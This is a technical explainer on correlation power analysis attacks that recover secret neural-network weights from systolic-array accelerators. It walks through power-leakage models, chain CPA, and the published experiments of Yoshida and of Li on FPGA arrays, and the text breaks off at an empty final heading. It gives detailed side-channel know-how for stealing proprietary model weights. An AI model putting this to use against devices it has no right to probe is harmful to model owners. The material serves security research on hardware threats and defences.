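# Recovering neural network weights from systolic-array accelerators by correlation power analysis

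## Systolic arrays, secret weights and correlation power analysis

A neural network computes with learned numbers called weights, which its developers set by training and often keep secret because good ones are expensive to produce. Many of the chips that run neural networks do their multiplications in a systolic array, a grid of small identical arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours in step with a clock. The current such a chip draws varies slightly with the numbers inside it. Correlation power analysis (CPA) is a statistical method for inferring those numbers from the variations in current. An attacker who knows the chip's inputs guesses a weight, calculates how power consumption would vary if the guess were right, and compares the result with measurements. Cryptographers developed the method to extract keys from smart cards, and researchers later applied it to neural networks.

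### From a layer to a matrix

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more learned number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function replaces negative totals with zero. In the notation of Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, the output is

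y = Activation(Σ weight · x + bias).

The sum of products is a dot product, and a layer contains one for every neuron. A layer with three inputs and three neurons has nine weights, which fit into a 3 by 3 matrix b with one column per neuron. Three sets of inputs make the rows of a second matrix, a. Multiplying the two gives a matrix c that contains every neuron's sum for every set of inputs. Its first entry is

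c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₃b₃₁.

*Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a chip that computes exactly this product, with the b values as the secret.

Training mostly uses floating-point numbers. For inference (running the trained network), developers often round the weights to integers of about 8 bits, a step called quantisation. They do this to save energy, since an 8-bit integer multiplication can use a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point one. Quantisation also helps an attacker, because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values and a computer can try them all.

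### One dot product, clock cycle by clock cycle

Fetching a number from a large memory uses much more power than doing arithmetic with it. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, gave this as the reason for the systolic design of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which had been running in the company's data centres since 2015. In a systolic array, each fetched number passes from one arithmetic unit to the next, and each unit uses it in a calculation. The idea dates from the 1970s. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, wrote that a 256 by 256 array reuses fetched data more than a hundred times.

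Each unit, or processing element (PE), has a multiplier, an adder and a few registers. A register is a row of one-bit memory cells that takes on a new value when the clock ticks. On every tick, the PE multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total, an operation called multiply-accumulate (MAC).

In a weight-stationary array, the type Google uses, each weight stays in its PE during the computation. Suppose a neuron has the weights 3, 4 and 2. The chip first loads them into three neighbouring PEs. Then the inputs arrive, say 5, 1 and 6. In the first cycle, the first PE computes 5 × 3 and writes 15 into its result register. In the second cycle, this partial sum moves to the second PE, which adds 1 × 4 and writes 19 into its own register. In the third cycle, the third PE adds 6 × 2 to get the complete dot product, 31.

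The first PE started on the next set of inputs, here 2, 7 and 1, as soon as it had passed on the 15.

| Cycle | PE holding weight 3 | PE holding weight 4 | PE holding weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 3 = 15 | | |
| 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 15 + 1 × 4 = 19 | |
| 3 | next set | 6 + 7 × 4 = 34 | 19 + 6 × 2 = 31 |
| 4 | next set | next set | 34 + 1 × 2 = 36 |

For this to work, the inputs have to enter staggered, each one cycle after the one before. After a PE multiplies an input by its weight, it passes the input to a PE in the next row. The 5, for example, moves from the PE holding the weight 3 to one holding the first weight of the next neuron. The work therefore moves diagonally across the grid, and once the grid is full, every PE does a multiplication every cycle.

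A wavefront array does the same arithmetic, but both inputs and weights move through it, and each PE keeps its own partial sum until the dot product is complete. For example, if a PE receives the pairs (5, 3), (1, 4) and (6, 2) on successive ticks, its result register goes from 0 to 15, then 19, then 31. All PEs in a column receive the same weights but different inputs.

The two designs give identical answers, but the values stored in their PEs change differently. In the weight-stationary example, the first PE goes from 15 to 6 because the next value it stores belongs to a different dot product. The wavefront PE goes from 15 to 19. An attacker needs to know which transition occurred to predict the power consumption of that step.

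### How large real arrays are

Yoshida and colleagues built both designs with nine PEs, in a 3 by 3 grid. Google's first TPU had 256 by 256, or 65,536, more than seven thousand times as many, and each multiplied 8-bit integers. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, Cloud TPUs before v6e have arrays of 128 by 128, while v6e and TPU7x went back to 256 by 256, and a chip can contain several arrays. The eighth generation still has a matrix multiply unit at its centre (Gupta and Mugazambi, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, April 2026). Existing designs outside Google can be much smaller, such as the accelerator with 8 by 8 PEs discussed in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026).

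Even the large arrays hold far fewer weights than the networks they run. Jouppi and colleagues' six benchmark applications had between 5 million and 100 million weights each. The chip therefore works through a network in tiles of 65,536 weights. A network of 20 million weights needs about 300 tiles, so each PE holds hundreds of different secret weights, one after another, during a single inference.

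Accelerators also differ in number format. The Cloud TPU documentation describes multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers and accumulating the results in 32 bits, so the figure of 256 candidates applies to integer accelerators such as the first TPU and many small devices.

### Why a flipping bit draws current

Almost all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits. A CMOS memory cell that keeps its value draws only a small leakage current. To change from 0 to 1 or back, the circuit has to charge or discharge a tiny capacitance, and for an instant a short-circuit current flows as well. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for this dynamic power:

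P = α · C · V² · f,

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the fraction of the circuit that switches. The designer fixes the first three. The fourth depends on the data.

Two counts describe how the data affects power consumption. The Hamming weight of a number is how many ones its binary form contains. For example, 15 is 01111 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 4. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many bits differ between them. When the wavefront register above goes from 15 (01111) to 19 (10011), three bits flip, and when it then goes to 31 (11111), two flip. If a register starts at zero, the Hamming distance equals the Hamming weight of the new value.

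Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, turned this into a model in 2004. They wrote the power W at a given moment as

W = a · H + b,

where H is the Hamming distance, a is the power one flipped bit costs, and b is everything else going on in the chip and the measuring equipment. The model assumes that every bit costs the same and that a flip from 0 to 1 costs as much as a flip from 1 to 0. Sanjaya and colleagues describe a refinement, the switching distance, that gives the two directions different costs. But the rough version does well enough in practice. On real chips Brier and colleagues often found correlations between 60% and over 90% when comparing its predictions with measured power.

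The correlation here is Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely two series of numbers rise and fall together. For N measurements Pₙ and N predictions Hₙ, with averages P̄ and H̄, it is

ρ = Σ(Pₙ − P̄)(Hₙ − H̄) / √[Σ(Pₙ − P̄)² · Σ(Hₙ − H̄)²].

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1, with values near 0 when the two series have no linear relation. Multiplying all the measurements by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change it, so the attacker never needs to know a or the constant part of b.

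The varying part of b lowers the correlation. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of a · H divided by the variance of b. Even a perfect prediction reaches a correlation of only √(SNR / (1 + SNR)), by the formula of Brier and colleagues. That is about 0.71 when signal and noise have equal variance and about 0.1 when the noise variance is a hundred times larger. In a systolic array, the PEs that the attacker is not targeting contribute to the noise.

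### From smart cards to neural networks

In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun showed how much power measurements could reveal. They described a modest setup in which a small resistor, of 50 ohms for instance, is placed in series with a chip's power or ground connection. The voltage across the resistor, divided by its resistance, gives the current. A trace is one recording of the current during a computation. Sampling a one-millisecond computation five million times a second yields a trace of 5,000 points.

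Kocher and colleagues attacked DES, then a widely used cipher, running on smart cards. The attacker guesses six bits of the key and uses the guess to predict one bit inside the computation for each recorded encryption. The attacker then sorts the power traces into two groups by whether the predicted bit was 0 or 1, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero, but the right guess leaves a spike at the moments when the chip handles that bit. In one measurement the spike was about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point, and visible only because the attackers averaged over 10,000 traces. Kocher and colleagues reported extracting keys from almost 50 different products.

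Predicting a single bit ignores the other bits in the same register, so wrong guesses sometimes produced spikes too, called ghost peaks. Brier and colleagues gave an example from DES in which a wrong guess predicts the target bit correctly in 56 cases out of 64. They addressed this with CPA, which predicts the number of flipped bits in the whole machine word and correlates that number with the power.

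For a neural network, the secret is a weight instead of part of a key. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks running on two ordinary microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel chip and a 32-bit ARM chip. They used a small antenna close to the chip instead of a resistor, since changing currents also produce an electromagnetic signal. They fed in random inputs, recorded 1,000 traces for each of several test weights, and looked at the moment the processor stored the product of a known input and the secret weight. The Hamming weight was the right count to use because the data bus in these processors returns to all zeros before each transfer.

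Their weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have too many possible values to test them all, so they recovered each weight byte by byte and accepted limited precision. In one case the attack returned 0.890625 where the true weight was 0.89. An error this small hardly affects a network's output, whereas a cryptographic key must be recovered exactly. But a key is short, while a network may have millions or billions of parameters to recover, as Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*.

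A systolic array is harder to attack than a microcontroller because it does many multiplications at once instead of one at a time.

### A toy attack by hand

Suppose a PE has the secret weight 3 and its result register holds zero before each multiplication. The attacker sends the inputs 1, 2, 5 and 7. The products are 3, 6, 15 and 21, in binary 11, 110, 1111 and 10101, with Hamming weights 2, 2, 4 and 3. If the chip draws 10 units of power plus 2 for every flipped bit, the attacker measures 14, 14, 18 and 16.

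The attacker does not know the products, but can work out what each candidate weight would have produced. For candidate 5 the products would be 5, 10, 25 and 35, with Hamming weights 2, 2, 3 and 3. Subtracting the averages leaves −1.5, −1.5, 2.5 and 0.5 for the measurements and −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the predictions. The products of these pairs add up to 3. The squares add up to 11 and 1, so the correlation is 3 / √11, or about 0.90. The same sum for the other small candidates gives this ranking:

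| Candidate | Predicted Hamming weights | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined |

The right weight scores 1. So does 6, because doubling a number shifts its binary digits one place to the left without changing how many of them are ones. This ambiguity, called aliasing, causes difficulty in the experiments. Candidate 7 predicts the same power for all four inputs, so no correlation can be calculated for it, and an attacker would add more inputs.

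Noise makes more inputs necessary anyway. If the four readings had been 14.5, 13.5, 17 and 17, each off by at most one unit, candidate 5 would have scored 0.97 and the true weight only 0.88. With only four measurements, a wrong candidate can easily score highest in this way. Over thousands of traces the errors tend to cancel, and the gap between 0.90 and 1 becomes visible, although noise lowers both figures. The result still only ranks the candidates and doesn't prove which is correct. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes a candidate with consistently high correlation only as more likely to be the secret weight.

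In a real attack on 8-bit weights, the attacker repeats this for all 256 candidates at every point of the traces, since the exact moment of the multiplication is usually unknown at first. Once the attacker knows that the first weight is 3, they can compute the first partial sum for every input, so the second MAC again contains a single unknown. Recovering three weights this way takes 3 × 256 = 768 guesses, while guessing all three together would take 256³, or almost 17 million. However, a mistake on the first weight spoils the predictions for those that follow.

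### What the attacker needs

The calculation above requires the attacker to have several things beforehand. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of physical attacks on neural networks, collects the assumptions behind published attacks. The attacker is close enough to the device to record its power consumption or electromagnetic emission, and the device has no countermeasures. When the goal is to recover weights, the attacker also knows the input values and, in many attacks, the network's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers). The attacker is passive, choosing inputs as any user may and otherwise only taking measurements.

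In the attack by Yoshida and colleagues, the attacker needs all of this and the hardware design, without which they cannot calculate what the registers contain. Of the attacks that Horváth and colleagues compare, only this one and an earlier one by Yoshida's group require knowledge of the hardware design. In Yoshida's attack, the attacker does not have to see the network's output. But the group assumes that the attacker knows everything about the network, including any bias values, except its weights, and concedes that this is an advantage. They justify the assumption on the grounds that many products use well-known network architectures and standard or open-source hardware. That seems fair for a hobbyist's board but more doubtful for a commercial chip whose maker publishes little about its design.

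Horváth and colleagues also list access to an identical device that the attacker can practise on. Plain CPA does not require this device, though some stronger attacks do.

Physical access is most plausible for edge devices, such as cameras, drones and sensors, which do their computing on the device itself and which anybody can buy and take apart. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. A TPU in a Google data centre is much harder for outsiders to reach.

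### Why encrypting the memory does not stop the leak

A simpler way to steal the weights would be to read them from memory. Google's first TPU kept its weights in a separate 8-gigabyte memory outside the chip, and an attacker can tap the wires between two chips. Encryption is the obvious protection, and Yoshida and colleagues assume that the manufacturer has used it. In their scenario, the weights are encrypted when they leave the factory and stay encrypted in the device's storage and on the memory bus. The accelerator decrypts them only inside its own chip, so an attacker who copies the memory or taps the bus gets nothing usable.

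The PE, however, has to multiply by the decrypted weight, because multiplying by the encrypted value would give a meaningless result. The result register therefore flips the same bits as it would in a device without encryption. CPA measures those flips, so neither a stronger cipher nor a better-guarded key prevents the attack.

One kind of encryption would help: homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and decrypt only the result, so that the real weights would never appear in the array. Méndez Real and Salvador judged in 2021 that it required more computation than the systems of the day could handle, and Yoshida and colleagues considered it unsuitable for cheap, low-power edge devices, which are the ones an attacker can most easily get hold of.

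## The first attack: nine weights from two small arrays

Researchers at Ritsumeikan University in Japan were the first to report recovering weights from a systolic array. They had started in 2019 with a single PE that did its multiplications one after another. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, they recovered 19 of 20 weights from its electromagnetic emission. Yoshida, Kubota and colleagues then attacked a wavefront array in *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack using Correlation Power Analysis against Systolic Array* (2020). Their journal paper of January 2021 covers that design and a weight-stationary array modelled on Google's TPU, each with nine PEs.

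### The chip and the measurements

Both arrays ran on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA sat on a board that Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology had developed for testing such attacks. The group put only the array on the chip, without the rest of the accelerator, so the measurements were probably cleaner than they would be on a finished product.

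Yoshida and colleagues set the nine secret weights themselves:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | −92 | 122 | 22 |
| Second weight | −20 | −16 | 46 |
| Third weight | −104 | −73 | 73 |

For each trace, they fed the array a 3 by 3 matrix of random 8-bit numbers and recorded the array's power consumption with an oscilloscope while it computed the whole matrix product. They took 20,000 traces from the wavefront array and 50,000 from the TPU-style array. Méndez Real and Salvador report 100,000 traces for the nine weights, which doesn't match the group's own counts. Every trace contains the activity of all nine PEs, so an attacker can use the same traces against each PE and only has to redo the calculation.

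In both arrays, each neuron's three weights are used in three of the nine dot products, one for each set of inputs, so the attacker gets three attempts to recover them. The group reported its results as successes out of nine attempts.

Since the inputs enter staggered, the PEs of such a small array never all work at once. In successive clock cycles, 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 of them are busy. The first PE does its first multiplication while the other eight are idle, which an attacker would rarely see in a large array in continuous use.

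### Why the first weight is the hardest

The attack targets the result register, which is 18 bits wide in these arrays. In the wavefront array, this register holds zero before the first multiplication, so the number of bits that flip is the Hamming weight of the first product. The attacker knows this starting value, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest replacing it with a random one as a defence.

An empty register sounds like a help to the attacker, but it causes the aliasing seen in the toy attack. Suppose the input is 5 and the candidates for the weight are 11, 22, 44 and 88:

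| Calculation | Product | Binary | Hamming weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 11 | 55 | 110111 | 5 |
| 5 × 22 | 110 | 1101110 | 5 |
| 5 × 44 | 220 | 11011100 | 5 |
| 5 × 88 | 440 | 110111000 | 5 |

Each weight is twice the one before, so no positive input can separate these four candidates.

Negative inputs do separate them, but only slightly. Chips usually store negative numbers in two's complement, which fills the unused places on the left with ones. In an 18-bit register, −55 contains 14 ones, −110 contains 13, −220 contains 12 and −440 contains 11, because each doubling pushes a one out on the left and brings in a zero on the right. This one-bit difference is small compared with the eight or nine bits that separate a positive product from a negative one here, so the predictions for 11 and 22 still correlate at more than 0.99 across all possible inputs.

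Yoshida and colleagues first saw this in a noise-free simulation. When the true weight was 22, it scored exactly 1, but 11, 44 and 88 scored almost as high. On the real chip, they examined neuron 1, whose first weight is −92. The correct value scored highest after about 200 traces, but other candidates stayed close behind even as the group added more. More traces average out random noise, but they can't separate candidates whose predictions are nearly the same. If the prediction model is slightly wrong, for example because some bits draw more power than others, a shifted candidate can permanently outscore the correct value.

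*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* describes a similar difficulty with another FPGA design and adds a second cause. Even with a single PE and 100,000 traces, the correct first weight did not score highest, because the chip was loading the next input at the same time, which affected power consumption more than the result register did. The researchers then attacked the second step, guessing the first two weights together. This worked, but required testing 65,536 combinations instead of 256.

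### How a partial sum breaks the tie

From the second multiplication on, the PE adds each new product to a partial sum. The product for a doubled weight is still a shifted copy of the product for the original weight, but the partial sum is not shifted, so the two totals are no longer shifted copies of each other.

The toy attack's true weight, 3, and its alias, 6, show the effect. Suppose the inputs are again 1, 2, 5 and 7, but the register holds 1, 4, 2 and 7 beforehand:

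| Input | Previous sum | New sum for weight 3 | Bits flipped | New sum for weight 6 | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 17 | 3 | 32 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 28 | 4 | 49 | 4 |

With the averages subtracted, the predictions for weight 3 are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and those for weight 6 are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between them is 2 / √6, or about 0.82. Without noise, the true weight still scores 1, and the attacker can now tell the two apart.

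In the group's simulation, the weight 22 stood out clearly from all other candidates once the register held a random number multiplied by −73. Similarly, on the chip, the second weight of neuron 1, −20, was well ahead of the other candidates after fewer than 100 traces.

However, the attacker has to calculate the partial sum from the first weight, which is the weight most likely to be wrong. Suppose the true weights are 6 and 4, and the attacker has wrongly settled on 3 for the first. With the inputs 5 and 1, the real register goes from 30 to 34, which flips four bits. The attacker believes it started at 15, and a second weight of 2 would take it to 17, which also flips four bits. Because halving both the partial sum and the second weight leaves the number of flipped bits unchanged, the attacker recovers 3 and 2 instead of 6 and 4, with no sign of an error.

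The errors on the real chip follow this pattern. For neuron 3, with the weights 22, 46 and 73, one attempt returned 11, 23 and 36. The first two are exact halves. Half of 73 is 36.5, so the attack returned a neighbouring whole number.

Weights of zero pose a different problem, which the experiment did not test because none of the nine weights was zero. In a wavefront array, a weight of zero leaves the register unchanged for every input, so the predicted number of flips is always zero and the correlation is undefined. An attacker would have to infer the zero from the poor fit of every other candidate. This could matter in practice, because developers often set many of a network's weights to zero to save computation.

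### Chain CPA

The second and third steps contain the information needed to correct a mistake in the first, but plain CPA has already made its choice by then. Guessing all three weights together would avoid this, but at the cost of almost 17 million guesses. Yoshida and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, chain CPA, which keeps several candidates for the first weight and lets the later steps decide between them. For neuron 3 it would go as follows:

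1. The attacker tests all 256 candidates for the first weight and keeps the J candidates with the highest correlations. With J = 4, the survivors might be 11, 22, 44 and 88.
2. For each survivor, the attacker calculates the partial sums that would follow from it, tests all 256 candidates for the second weight, and keeps only the best one. The first guess 22 leads to 46, and the first guess 11 leads to 23.
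3. The attacker does the same for the third weight. The chain 22, 46 continues with 73. The chain 11, 23 needs 36.5 and has to make do with 36 or 37, which fit less well.
4. The attacker compares the correlations that the four chains reached at the last step and accepts the chain with the highest.

The method tests 256 + J × 256 × 2 patterns, or 2,304 for J = 4, which is three times the work of plain CPA. It needs no new measurements, since it only processes the existing traces differently.

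The number of patterns also grows slowly with the length of the dot product. For a neuron with 256 weights, the same formula gives 256 + 4 × 256 × 255, or 261,376 patterns, which a laptop can easily handle, while brute force would be infeasible.

### The results

Plain CPA succeeded on seven of the nine PEs in the wavefront array and five of the nine dot products in the TPU-style array. Yoshida and colleagues reported that chain CPA succeeded on all nine PEs and seven of the nine dot products. Based on their published values, the table below lists every case where at least one of the two methods produced incorrect weights.

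| Array and attempt | True weights | Plain CPA | Chain CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavefront, neuron 2, first inputs | 122, −16, −73 | correct | 122, −16, 73 |
| Wavefront, neuron 2, second inputs | 122, −16, −73 | 61, −8, −36 | correct |
| Wavefront, neuron 3, first inputs | 22, 46, 73 | 11, 23, 36 | correct |
| TPU-style, neuron 1, second inputs | −92, −20, −104 | −46, −10, −52 | −23, −5, −26 |
| TPU-style, neuron 2, second inputs | 122, −16, −73 | 122, −16, −72 | 122, −16, −72 |
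| TPU-style, neuron 3, second inputs | 22, 46, 73 | 11, 23, 37 | correct |
| TPU-style, neuron 1, third inputs | −92, −20, −104 | correct | −23, −5, −26 |
| TPU-style, neuron 2, third inputs | 122, −16, −73 | 61, −8, −36 | correct |
| TPU-style, neuron 3, third inputs | 22, 46, 73 | 11, 23, 36 | correct |

Some published values do not fit the reported totals. In the wavefront array, chain CPA has 73 where the true weight is −73, although the text says that all nine PEs succeeded. This is probably a missing minus sign. In the TPU-style array, both methods have −72 instead of −73 in one place, and the group counted this as a success both times. Taken literally, the published values give eight out of nine for chain CPA on the wavefront array, and four and six out of nine for the two methods on the TPU-style array. The conclusion about neuron 2 stays the same, since chain CPA found −73 in the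 other two attempts on each array.

On the wavefront array, an attacker could have done without chain CPA by taking a majority vote, because plain CPA got each neuron right in at least two of three attempts. On the TPU-style array, the vote would have failed for neuron 3, where two of the three plain CPA attempts wrongly began with 11 and 23, and chain CPA corrected both.

The TPU-style errors all occurred with the second and third sets of inputs. In those cases, the first PE's register is no longer empty when the new product arrives, but holds the product of the same weight and the previous input. This does not help much, because a guess that is half the true weight halves both the old value and the new one. Noise probably contributes too, because the first set enters an idle array and the later sets enter a busy one.

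### An alias that survives the whole chain

Chain CPA made one case worse. With the third set of inputs, plain CPA had found neuron 1's weights correctly, and chain CPA replaced them with −23, −5 and −26. (The text of the journal paper places this failure in the second set of inputs, but by the published values plain CPA was already wrong there.)

The wrong answer is exactly a quarter of the right one, which is possible because the weights −92, −20 and −104 are all multiples of four. Every partial sum is then also a quarter of its true value, which is the same binary pattern shifted two places to the right. The predicted number of flips is identical at every step, except when the total changes sign, where the shifted version predicts two more. The partial sum helps distinguish tied candidates only if it stays fixed while the new product shifts, and here both shift together.

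This also explains why chain CPA worked for the other two neurons. Both have an odd third weight, which cannot be halved exactly, so the wrong chain fits badly at the last step. Neuron 1, however, has no odd weight. Chain CPA kept four candidates for its first weight, including the quarter-size version that plain CPA would have eliminated, and a little noise was enough to put that version ahead at the end.

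Yoshida and colleagues concluded that they had recovered six of the nine weights uniquely and narrowed the other three to two possible patterns. An attacker who chose between these patterns by majority vote would pick the wrong one, because it came up in two of the three attempts.

This problem should be rarer in real neurons, which have more weights. A single odd weight anywhere in the column breaks the exact tie, if the measurements are good enough to register the difference. If about half of all weights are even, the chance that all the weights in a neuron are even is one in eight for three weights and about one in a million for 20. In this one respect, an array with only three weights per neuron makes the attack look weaker than it is.

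### Would a larger array fall too?

Yoshida and colleagues wrote that an attacker could "in principle" use a similar procedure on a larger systolic array if the array has registers that store accumulated results and the attacker can calculate how the values in them change. If the traces are too noisy, they suggested taking more of them or measuring the electromagnetic emission close to a specific PE.

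Chain CPA is consistent with this because its calculation still takes little compute, but there is doubt about the measurements. In *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, Potluri and Koushanfar (2024) argued that in an array of 256 by 256 PEs, the activity of the other weights is noise to an attacker trying to recover one weight, and that no correlation remains. However, they also listed whether such correlations can be extracted as an open problem.

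Their first statement is too strong if the PEs' contributions are independent of one another. Suppose that n busy PEs cause equally large variations in power and that there is no other noise. The SNR for one PE is then 1 / (n − 1), and the formula of Brier and colleagues gives a maximum correlation of 1 / √n. That is 0.33 for nine PEs and 1/256, or about 0.004, for 65,536 PEs. The random error of a correlation calculated from N traces is roughly 1 / √N, so a correlation of 0.004 would be four times its error after about a million traces.

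A million traces is a large but not unreasonable number. The estimate is optimistic because the oscilloscope and the rest of the chip add noise, and because distinguishing the correct weight's correlation from those of its aliases is much harder than distinguishing it from zero. The estimate also relies on the assumption of independence, which is reasonable for the group's arrays because their PEs work on different random inputs at any given moment. However, *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* reports failures with as few as eight PEs when they all receive the same input.

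An attacker who can choose the inputs can also try to keep all but a few PEs quiet by setting most of the inputs to zero. Potluri and Koushanfar describe this as a way of making parallel hardware behave more like serial hardware. The group in Japan used only random inputs and did not test any of these measures on a larger array. Their demonstration with nine PEs cannot show whether the attack scales to larger and different systolic arrays, which Méndez Real and Salvador concluded still needed investigation.

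### How would an attacker know that the weights are right?

The group could mark each attempt as a success or a failure because it had set the weights itself. A real attacker would not know the correct weights. For neuron 1 of the TPU-style array, the attacker would have two sets of three weights and no indication from the traces of which set was correct.

Yoshida and colleagues outlined a possible way to check the recovered weights. The attacker loads them into a second device, gives both devices the same inputs, and compares the outputs. If the outputs match for every input, the weights may be correct. Unlike the attack itself, this check requires access to the target's output. A camera that only opens a gate, for example, might reveal very little about what its network calculated.

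With nine weights and a visible result, the check would be easy. Dividing all of neuron 1's weights by four makes its sum a quarter of the true value, and a few inputs would expose the error. In a full network, the attacker usually sees only the final output, to which thousands of neurons have contributed. A mismatch there shows that some weight is wrong but not which one. If 20 neurons each had two candidate patterns left, the attacker would have more than a million combinations to try.

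A match is not conclusive either. Many networks return only a category, such as "cat" or "dog", and a weight of −72 instead of −73 might not change the category for any input the attacker tries. That may not matter to someone who only wants a working copy, but an undetected error can also spoil the rest of the attack, because the attacker has to use the weights recovered from the first layer to calculate the inputs to the second. Horváth and colleagues found in simulations that errors spreading from layer to layer make existing methods of extracting weights inefficient.

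Yoshida and colleagues knew of no study showing how to confirm individual weights from a device's inputs and outputs, and they left the problem to future research.

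## Recovering weights column by column with an identical device

Yoshida and colleagues' attack needed only the target device and knowledge of its hardware design. Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, also considered a stronger attacker, who owns an identical device and can load any weights into it. This makes their attack a profiled one, which begins with measurements on a device whose secrets the attacker already knows. They call it differential power analysis, but it ranks guesses by Pearson correlation, so it is a form of CPA.

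The group, at the University of Texas at Austin, built two weight-stationary arrays for signed 8-bit weights on a SAKURA-G FPGA board. One was a single column of three PEs, which computes the dot product for one neuron. The other had three such columns side by side. As in Google's design, the inputs move across the columns and the partial sums move down them.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The chip signalled the start of each computation, and its clock ran at only 1.5 MHz, so the oscilloscope could take about 333 samples per clock cycle. Commercial chips are much faster. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) inferred a 500 MHz clock for Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices outside the data centre. At that speed, the Texas group's sampling rate would give one sample per cycle.

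### One column with 20,000 traces

The single column held the weights 120, 73 and −96. To recover the first weight, Li and colleagues predicted how many bits flip in the first PE's result register when the weight's product with one input is replaced by its product with the next. With 100,000 traces, the correct value ranked only near 50th among the 256 candidates.

Shifted-weight aliasing explains a few of the wrong candidates, such as 60 and 30, but not dozens. The rest probably score high because of how chips store negative numbers. When the input changes sign, the product changes sign for every candidate, which flips most of the register's upper bits. With the weight 120, changing the input from 3 to 5 takes the product from 360 to 600 and flips four bits of a 16-bit register, while changing it from 3 to −5 flips eight. For the unrelated candidate 100, the same two changes flip four and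 nine bits. The predictions for many wrong weights therefore rise and fall almost together with those for the right one, so small inaccuracies in the power model can determine how the candidates rank.

The second and third weights did not have this problem. When Li and colleagues assumed they already knew the first weight, 120, the correct values of both ranked first. They also compared the predictions for all pairs of candidates, and found that different guesses were strongly correlated for the first weight but almost uncorrelated for the second, where the PE adds its product to a partial sum.

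They therefore used the same idea as chain CPA but kept the 50 best guesses for the first weight instead of four, and chose among the 50 resulting combinations at the last step. This requires 256 + 50 × 256 × 2 = 25,856 patterns, which is still a trivial amount of computing.

The method recovered all three weights. Li and colleagues increased the number of traces in steps of 10,000 and found that 20,000 were enough. The correct combination of weights then had a correlation of only 0.063, but this is about nine times the random error expected from 20,000 traces. The middle weight, 73, is odd, which helped rule out a column with every weight halved.

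### Three columns and 460,000 traces

On the array with three columns, the same procedure recovered only the last column, the one furthest from where the inputs enter, using 20,000 traces. For the other two columns, the right combination was still not among the 50 finalists after 460,000 traces, when the group ran out of measurement time.

Li and colleagues then gave the attacker an identical device, set all its weights to zero, and fed it the same inputs as the target. Every partial sum in the second device stays at zero, so its traces contain the power for moving the inputs but none for the MAC results. Subtracting each of these template traces from the matching target trace should leave mainly the power that the attack needs. The subtraction helped very little. The right combination for the first column now appeared among the finalists, but in 32nd place.

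To test whether too few traces or too much noise had caused the failure, the group simulated the array without noise. In the simulation, power depended only on how many bits flipped in the input and result registers. The attack still failed on the same two columns.

Li and colleagues then returned to the real chip to test whether the columns interfered with one another. They loaded weights into one column at a time, leaving the other two at zero, and could now recover the weights from each column.

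| Attack on the 3 by 3 array | Column 1: 23, −107, 74 | Column 2: 120, 73, −96 | Column 3: −6, −31, 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target device only | not among the 50 finalists | not among the finalists | recovered, 20,000 traces |
| With all-zero templates subtracted | 32nd of 50 | not among the finalists | recovered, 20,000 traces |
| Noise-free simulation, target only | 45th of 50 | not among the finalists | recovered, 10,000 traces |
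| Only one column active | recovered, 30,000 traces | recovered, 20,000 traces | recovered, 30,000 traces |

The group also tried predicting power from the number of ones in the result register and from the flips of a single bit. Neither method recovered any column, including the last.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yoshida and colleagues, who had recovered most of the weights from their own 3 by 3 weight-stationary array with 50,000 traces. One difference is that some of their attempts targeted the moment when the first product enters an empty register and fewer PEs are busy. But they also succeeded with later inputs for two of the three neurons. Li and colleagues compared their work only with the Yoshida group's earlier attack on a single PE, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

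### Why neighbouring columns interfere

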